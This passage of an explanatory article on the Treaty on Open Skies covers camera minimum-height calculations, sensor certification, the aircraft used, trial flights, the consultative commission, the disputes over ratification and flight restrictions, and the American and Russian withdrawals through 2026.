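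If a camera flies over the target at 1,500 metres and resolves bars 25 centimetres wide, and the contrast in the picture is exactly 0.4, the last term is 1 and the minimum height is 1,500 × 30/25 = 1,800 metres. The camera is therefore too sharp to use at 1,500 metres. If the contrast was 0.5, the bars were easier to resolve than at the reference contrast of 0.4, where the camera would have resolved less. The formula corrects for this by multiplying the result by (0.4/0.5)^0.45, or about 0.90, which lowers the minimum to about 1,630 metres. A real mission would use the average from at least five such passes.

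A sharper lens therefore gives an observer no extra detail. It only means the crew must fly higher, which can help because each picture then covers a wider strip of ground.

D. G. Armstrong, a specialist whom Dunay and colleagues cite, objected that the formula might be inadequate because haze also affects resolution. Later American test data matched the formula well, at least in clear weather.

Pilots also needed to convert a height above the ground into an altitude above sea level. In *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994), the Open Skies Consultative Commission instructed them to add Hmin to the elevation of the highest ground on each leg of the route. If the highest ground on a leg is at 1,000 metres, a camera with an Hmin of 1,800 metres has to fly at 2,800 metres. Where the ground on that leg is only 200 metres above sea level, the camera is 2,600 metres above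 it and resolves about 43 centimetres instead of 30. Observers therefore lose detail over valleys, although planning shorter legs would reduce the loss.

Crews then correct the altitude for temperature and air pressure, because an altimeter calculates altitude from pressure. If air traffic rules require a standard cruising altitude, crews fly at the nearest suitable one, and the resolution may then differ from 30 centimetres by up to five centimetres.

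Radar needed a different test, since its resolution does not depend on the aircraft's height. In October and November 1992, Danish, Russian and Canadian aircraft carried three very different radars over test targets in Hungary to find out whether one method could calibrate them all. The trial succeeded, and on 10 December the OSCC adopted a procedure in Decision 7. Technicians set out nine metal corner reflectors in a square, 100 to 120 metres apart. Each has three surfaces at right angles that send the radar signal back towards the aircraft, so the reflector appears as a bright spot in the image. Analysts measure the width of each spot at about 71 per cent of its peak strength and average the nine results. The equivalent rules for video and infrared sensors followed in October 1994.

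### Certification

Before a type of aircraft can make treaty flights, other members have the right to examine it and its sensors. This examination, called certification, follows a set order under Annex D.

A state presenting an aircraft for certification gives at least 60 days' notice. Up to 40 people may take part, with no more than four from any one state, unless the members agree otherwise. At least 14 days before certification, the presenting state provides a description of every part of each sensor, photographs and operating instructions. Before the inspection starts, it also provides data on the lenses and film, and results from the owner's tests showing how resolution changes with height.

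During the ground inspection, the visitors have up to three eight-hour periods to examine the aircraft. They can see all of it, have panels opened where a sensor or its connections are hidden, and watch a demonstration of each sensor. They may take measurements and keep their notes, which the hosts cannot examine. They may not damage or alter anything.

On test flights, the aircraft flies over the target in clear daylight at least five times with each combination of camera, lens, film and filter. Visitors can inspect the target on site. Germany painted its target on folding aluminium sheets, with 19 pairs of black bars from 50 to 6.25 centimetres wide. Each pair is about 11 per cent narrower than the one before.

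Technicians first process a test strip with 21 shades of grey to check the chemicals and equipment, then develop the film in front of the visitors. Ten analysts from different countries examine the negatives through a magnifier, and each picks the narrowest pair of bars they can still tell apart. The organisers drop the highest and lowest readings and average the other eight. Averaging matters because a one-step disagreement on the German target changes the calculated height by about 12 per cent.

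The participants enter the results into the formula and record a minimum height for each combination in the report. They have to agree on the report, and the aircraft stays out of service until they resolve any dispute. States that did not take part cannot reject the conclusions. If a country owns several identical aircraft with identical sensors, it needs to present only one.

Germany rehearsed the whole procedure at Köln-Wahn in June 1997. Twenty countries wanted to attend, and the 40 observers split into three groups that rotated between the aircraft, the film laboratory and a target 80 kilometres away. All 24 combinations passed.

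At a joint rehearsal at Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, in August 2001, German and French targets gave minimum heights that differed by 20 per cent because their bars had different spacing. For a camera with a minimum of 1,800 metres, that is about 360 metres, far more than the disagreements that the ten readings were meant to smooth out. Dunay and colleagues recommended a single type of target. In December 2001 the OSCC gave each state the right to name the target for its own certification, so the same discrepancy could still arise.

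Certification establishes what a type of aircraft may do. Before each mission, a pre-flight inspection checks that the aircraft still matches the certified description and carries nothing else. When the observer brings the aircraft, the host may send up to ten inspectors with X-ray and ultrasound devices and a video probe for looking into closed spaces. They look for the hidden sensors that had worried the Soviet military. When the host supplies the aircraft, up to five inspectors from the observing side check only the sensors.

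If doubts remain, a demonstration flight of up to two hours can settle them. If the host country finds the visiting aircraft's camera too sharp, it may propose a higher minimum altitude for that mission, or prohibit the flight if the problem remains. Dunay and colleagues expected few such requests for aircraft that had passed certification and had not changed since.

### The aircraft

Most governments used or converted aircraft they already had, and the aircraft varied with their needs. A long-range jet suits flights over Siberia, while a smaller propeller aircraft is better for flying below cloud.

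The United States chose the Boeing OC-135B, a four-engined jet that could cross the Atlantic. Its range was about 6,000 kilometres at an altitude of 6,000 metres but half that at 1,000 metres, because jets burn much more fuel at low altitude. Germany converted a Tupolev Tu-154M that could fly over Siberia with one refuelling stop. It crashed in September 1997, three months after the Köln-Wahn rehearsal, and Germany did not replace it at the time. Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria, Romania and the Czech Republic used the Antonov An-30, a propeller aircraft with a range of 1,500 kilometres at 1,000 metres. Hungary used the similar An-26, and Britain used an Andover.

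Ten NATO members, among them Canada, France and Italy, shared a container of sensors that fitted under the wing of their Lockheed C-130 transport aircraft. Sharing this "pod" saved them the cost of ten sets of cameras, but only one country could use it at a time. Crews could not reload film or fix a faulty camera in flight, and after each mission they had to take the pod off and return it to storage in Brussels.

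Although governments had bargained over sensors for two years, early Open Skies aircraft carried fewer types than the treaty allowed. *Open Skies in turbulence*, a 2023 article, reports that the first aircraft used only black-and-white film cameras, some with 1970s technology. Dunay and colleagues list video cameras on several aircraft by May 2004, but no infrared scanner or radar in service. The German scanner was in storage, and the American and Russian ones were still in development.

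### Trial flights and low cloud

Between 1992 and the end of 2001, members carried out about 350 trial missions, and every signatory except Iceland and Kyrgyzstan took part. Another 42 flights involved states outside the treaty, such as Finland, Sweden and Bosnia and Herzegovina. There were 64 missions in 1999, equal to 39 per cent of the flights in the first distribution of quotas. Germany took part in 38 per cent of all trial flights, and Russia took part more often after 1996.

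These missions followed most of the treaty's rules, but they were voluntary. The states involved shared the images only with one another, and hosts kept some airspace closed. The trials were therefore a better test of the cameras and procedures than of the promise of full access.

Even so, some of the pictures had military value. German flights covered the Black Sea fleet and sites beyond the Urals where Russia was reducing weapons under the CFE Treaty. The Soviet Union had moved its tanks to that region in 1990. In June 1999 a Russian crew flew over American bases in Germany while the United States was assembling its force for Kosovo. Members also found uses outside arms control. After Hurricane Mitch struck Central America in 1998, an American OC-135B took more than 15,000 photographs of the region.

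The early trials showed that low cloud was a bigger obstacle than the negotiators had allowed for. If a camera has a minimum height of 1,800 metres and the cloud base is at 1,200, the crew must either photograph the cloud or fly below it and break the resolution limit. Radar could image the ground through cloud, but at a resolution of three metres its pictures contained so little information that some participants doubted they were worth the cost.

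The practical solution was to fit filters that blurred the image slightly, which lowered the minimum height in the formula and let crews fly under the cloud with the same 30-centimetre resolution on the ground. With such a filter, the pod's panoramic camera could operate at 786 metres, although it then covered a strip only 4.3 kilometres wide. Trial crews found that 800 to 1,000 metres was about as low as they could usefully work.

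An aircraft's certified minimum height depended heavily on its camera. In 2002, Ukraine's vertical cameras had minimum heights of 1,073 and 2,993 metres in different configurations, while Hungary's lowest was 1,972 metres. Under a cloud base of 1,500 metres, the Ukrainian aircraft could still take pictures in the lower configuration, but the Hungarian aircraft could not.

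## The Vienna commission, ratification and the treaty in force, 1992–2026

### The Open Skies Consultative Commission

The signed treaty left many details open, including the test procedures for sensors and each year's distribution of flights. Members settle these in the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), where each has a seat. The commission began work on 2 April 1992, nine days after the signing and almost ten years before the treaty entered into force.

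The commission reviews the flight quotas every year, decides whether members may upgrade sensors or add new types of sensor, and rules on applications to join the treaty. It also hears disputes that the states concerned cannot settle themselves. If an international organisation such as the OSCE wants an extra flight over a country in a crisis, the commission considers the request, but the country must consent.

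The commission takes all decisions by consensus, so any member can block one. This worked well for technical questions. Dunay and colleagues count 24 legally binding decisions by 2000, among them the formula for minimum flight height. Working groups on costs, sensors, notifications and flight rules prepared these decisions. The commission also had to divide Czechoslovakia's quota between its two successors. Its work slowed after 1995 because some signatories had still not ratified the treaty, but Russia became more accommodating in the same period. Members then agreed on a simpler form of certification, in which a state submits minimum heights it has already measured and the others confirm them. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* now puts the total at more than 90 decisions.

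Consensus worked badly when a question touched on sovereignty. Turkey vetoed Cyprus's 2002 application to join. Greece later insisted that every agenda mention the application, while Turkey argued that a failed application had no place there. The dispute kept the commission from taking any decisions between January 2011 and July 2012, according to *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018).

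### Ten years to enter into force

The treaty needed 20 ratifications, including those of its two custodians, Canada and Hungary, and of every state with a large quota. In practice this gave Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey a veto. Belarus most likely had one too, because it shared a quota with Russia.

Most governments ratified the treaty without difficulty. The U.S. Senate approved it with no opposing votes, and 22 states had ratified it by mid-1995. Only Ukraine, Russia and Belarus could still delay its entry into force, and they did so for another six years.

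Ukraine's parliament failed to approve the treaty in 1996 and 1998. Some officials feared espionage, but money was a bigger worry. Ukraine would have to prepare airfields for foreign crews, and it doubted it could afford to use all its own flights. Dunay and colleagues accept the concern about airfields but not the one about flights, since a state does not have to use its active quota. Ukraine ratified the treaty in March 2000.

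President Boris Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Russian parliament, the Duma, in September 1994, but it was held up until after he had resigned. Many officers remembered the U-2 flights and expected more spying, but Dunay and colleagues attribute the delay more to the long deadlock between Yeltsin and the Duma. The United States also did not press hard for ratification, because it cared more about getting Russia to ratify a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons.

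An analytical note written for the Duma in February 2001 argued for ratification. It estimated that Open Skies would add 6 to 7 per cent to the information Russia collected, in a range where it had almost none. Dunay and colleagues take this range to mean pictures with a resolution of 30 to 60 centimetres, which Russian satellites could not supply. The note also argued that the flights would partly make up for Western superiority at little cost, and that Russia might earn money by leasing its aircraft to other members. It in effect answered the military's objection, since Russia would collect pictures as well as provide them.

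Russia and Belarus ratified in the spring of 2001 and deposited their documents on 2 November. The treaty entered into force 60 days later, on 1 January 2002. The OSCC approved the applications of Finland and Sweden that February, and by 2005 they had joined along with Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, bringing the membership to 34.

### The treaty in use

Regular flights began on 1 August 2002. Members had made about 1,500 by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bell and Wier count more than 500 American and allied flights over Russia by the end of 2018. In 2017, Russia used all 42 of its flights over NATO countries, seven of them over the United States, while the United States made 16 over Russia and Belarus.

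Flights under the treaty continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and war began in eastern Ukraine. Western states flew about twenty missions over the Russian side of the border between April and July. Unlike satellite images, the photographs did not have to be declassified before these states could share them with one another. The unarmed aircraft could not enter the war zone, and nobody flew over Crimea. Russia offered to include Crimea in flights over Russian territory, but the other members refused because accepting would have implied that it was Russian.

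Russia limited observation flights over Kaliningrad, its exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It argued that earlier flights, in particular a Polish one in 2014, had zigzagged across the small territory and disrupted civil aviation. The United States objected that nothing in the treaty allows a special limit for one region. The American argument is stronger, since observation flights have priority over ordinary air traffic.

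How much of Kaliningrad a flight could photograph within the 500-kilometre limit depended on the weather. The territory covers about 15,000 square kilometres. In clear conditions, the panoramic camera in the NATO members' shared pod could in theory photograph about 14,000 of them, if no strips overlapped. Under low cloud, the same camera covers a strip only 4.3 kilometres wide and could photograph about a seventh of the territory.

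After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. In May 2010 it rejected the plan for an American-Romanian flight that would have come within ten kilometres of Abkhazia, citing the treaty's ban on flying that close to a non-member's border. Almost every other government considers Abkhazia part of Georgia, which is a member, so in their view the ban did not apply. The two sides agreed on what the rule meant but disagreed about which territories were states, and the commission could not settle that because it works by consensus.

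Georgia responded in April 2012 by refusing any flight with Russian participants. Its legal position was weak because every member must accept flights and, as Spitzer notes, the treaty does not provide for suspending that duty towards one state. Russia had flown over Georgia once a year from 2004 to 2011, even after the war.

In October 2017, Russia asked for a flight over Georgia in 2018, and Georgia blocked the whole quota distribution for that year. The treaty provides for a fallback to the previous year's distribution, but members still made no regular flights in 2018. They agreed on quotas for 2019 only after Russia dropped its request. The Congressional Research Service instead attributes the interruption to an American objection to new Russian cameras, but that dispute arose in September 2018, when regular flights had already been suspended for eight months.

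On 20 September 2019, Russia refused to let an American and Canadian crew fly over a large military exercise in central Russia. If live firing made the airspace hazardous, the treaty's safety rule required Russia to suspend the firing or propose a change that kept the area in view. The refusal was arguably more serious than the border strip issue, since large exercises are among the things the treaty was meant to reveal.

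**American counter-restrictions.** From January 2018, the United States limited Russian flights over Hawaii, where its Pacific Fleet is based, and over the missile defence site at Fort Greely in Alaska. It also stopped Russian crews from using two air force bases. Washington called these "treaty compliant measures" meant to bring Russia back into compliance, while Moscow accused the United States of violations of its own. Bell and Wier consider the restrictions a natural response but note that they resolved nothing. Ordinary diplomacy did settle some disputes, including one over minimum altitudes in Chechnya.

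**Digital cameras.** The OSCC agreed on rules for digital cameras in May 2010, and Russia was the first to have one certified, in 2014. American critics worried that Russia could process digital pictures to extract more detail than the treaty was meant to allow. Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, raised this possibility before Congress in 2016. In September 2018, only the American delegation refused to sign the certification of a new Russian aircraft and its cameras. It relented eight days after the inspection ended.

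The treaty allows new equipment that stays within the resolution limits, and American experts had themselves found that the aircraft and cameras complied. Bell and Wier add that Russia could process commercial satellite pictures in the same way. The critics had a point about who gained more from the flights, since the note to the Duma had recommended the treaty partly because Russian satellites were inferior. Unequal benefit was a reason to reconsider membership, but it did not make the cameras illegal.

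### Did satellites make the flights redundant?

American officials had never expected to learn much from Open Skies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2000) reports broad agreement that the flights would add little to what the United States knew about Russian forces. Senators had suggested using fewer than the 42 permitted flights to save money. Later critics argued that the allies did not need the flights either, because they could buy commercial satellite pictures or rely on American intelligence.

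In 2004, the best commercial satellites had a resolution of 60 centimetres, twice as coarse as the treaty's limit for cameras. By 2018, they had caught up, at 30 centimetres. The main exception was heat sensing, where the treaty allows a resolution of 50 centimetres and commercial satellites offered only tens of metres. However, no member had yet used heat sensors on regular flights.

Aircraft can still fly below cloud and along a chosen route. Bell and Wier also claim an advantage in surprise, because a country can predict a satellite's pass three or four days ahead but learns an Open Skies route only 24 hours before take-off. This slightly overstates the advantage, since the host has already known for days that a crew is coming.

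The allies made a different argument, that most of them had no satellites comparable to America's. Spitzer lists the Baltic states, Finland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine among the members without their own reconnaissance satellites. Former U.S. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote that for such countries Open Skies was "their only means of alleviating security concerns" with timely overhead pictures, though "only" was an exaggeration once anyone could buy satellite images.

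But an Open Skies flight gives a country more control over its pictures, and makes them more credible, than buying them does. A Polish crew could choose what to photograph in Russia without asking Washington, and Russian officials on board would see the pictures being taken. That made it harder for Russia to dismiss the pictures as fakes, which Bell and Wier think mattered after the false American claims about Iraq. They also doubt that smaller allies wanted to depend on the United States for images. The flights were therefore useful to Poland and Estonia, though they may have added little for the United States.

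### The American and Russian withdrawals

The Trump administration gave six months' notice in May 2020, and the United States left the treaty on 22 November. The administration's main stated reason was Russia's restrictions on flights, including those over Kaliningrad and along the Georgian border, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports that the administration also said Moscow had "weaponized" the treaty to target critical infrastructure. This was a complaint about the treaty itself, which lets members photograph any point on one another's territory, including power stations and ports.

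It is unclear whether the withdrawal was legal under American law. Congress had required the administration to notify it 120 days before giving notice to the other members, and the administration did not. David Koplow, who teaches law at Georgetown University, examined the question in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a guest article on Michael Krepon's blog, and thought the outcome of a court case hard to predict. In 1979, the Supreme Court let President Jimmy Carter leave a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, but the deciding opinion relied on Congress as a whole not having acted, whereas Congress had passed a law about leaving Open Skies.

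As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the withdrawal. Rejoining would normally have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, although under one legal theory the Senate's original consent was still valid. Biden's administration told allies in March 2021 that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". In May it told Moscow that it would not rejoin.

In November 2020, Russia demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass pictures of Russia to Washington and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. The treaty already entitled Russia to fly over those bases and allowed only members to receive copies of the pictures. But Russia had some reason to want further assurance, because most of the other members were American allies that routinely shared intelligence with the United States.

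Russia's tactics made agreement unlikely. On 11 December 2020, Russia submitted a draft decision to the OSCC, which planned to discuss the matter in late January. On 22 December, it demanded binding acceptance by 1 January. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it would begin to withdraw.

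For months afterwards, Russian officials said they might stop the process if the United States came back, which suggests that American membership mattered more to them than the written promises. President Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, less than two weeks after Biden's refusal. In July, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told the other members, "The train has left," as quoted in *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* (Reif and Bugos, 2021). Russia left on 18 December.

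### The remaining members

The treaty is still in force among 32 states. The OSCC meets every month in Vienna, reviews flight quotas once a year and maintains its working groups.

The members have far less to observe. Almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, and Graef reports that more than half of Canada's were. NATO members have agreed not to use their quotas over one another. Now that Finland and Sweden have joined the alliance, that leaves them only Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine to observe. Ukraine has been at war with Russia since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Belarus, which had relied on Russian aircraft, decided not to make or accept flights in 2022. At the end of 2021, the members had still not agreed how to distribute the quotas for 2022.

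Some governments had nonetheless continued to invest. Germany was certifying a new Airbus A319, the first Open Skies aircraft of its type with an infrared sensor, and expected it to fly 20 missions a year, according to Fiorenza (2021). The aircraft photographed flood damage in western Germany in July 2021, before it was certified. Researchers have proposed similar flights for disaster relief and environmental monitoring, as well as observation flights in the Arctic. These might keep crews and aircraft in use, but they would not replace observation of Russian forces, which was why most members had joined.

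The treaty also appears in discussions of agreements on artificial intelligence. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, cites it as an example of states checking one another's conduct by observation. It adds that software is much harder to monitor because it spreads easily, and that controls on hardware alone would probably not prevent misuse.

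In November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that European governments were ready to discuss with Russia a revival of Open Skies and limits on missile deployments. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on unnamed European diplomats. *FT* (2026), from the Belarusian news site Charter 97, says that the Europeans had already proposed such talks to Moscow. Neither account mentions a Russian reply or an agreement.

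The report came out as Russia, Ukraine and the United States were beginning talks in Abu Dhabi without the Europeans, who wanted to take part. Ten days later, Ryabkov said he saw no grounds for formal negotiations on nuclear arms control, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He was not talking about Open Skies, and he added that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone. If Russia applied to rejoin the treaty, the OSCC would probably have to approve its application by consensus, which would give Ukraine and Georgia a veto.
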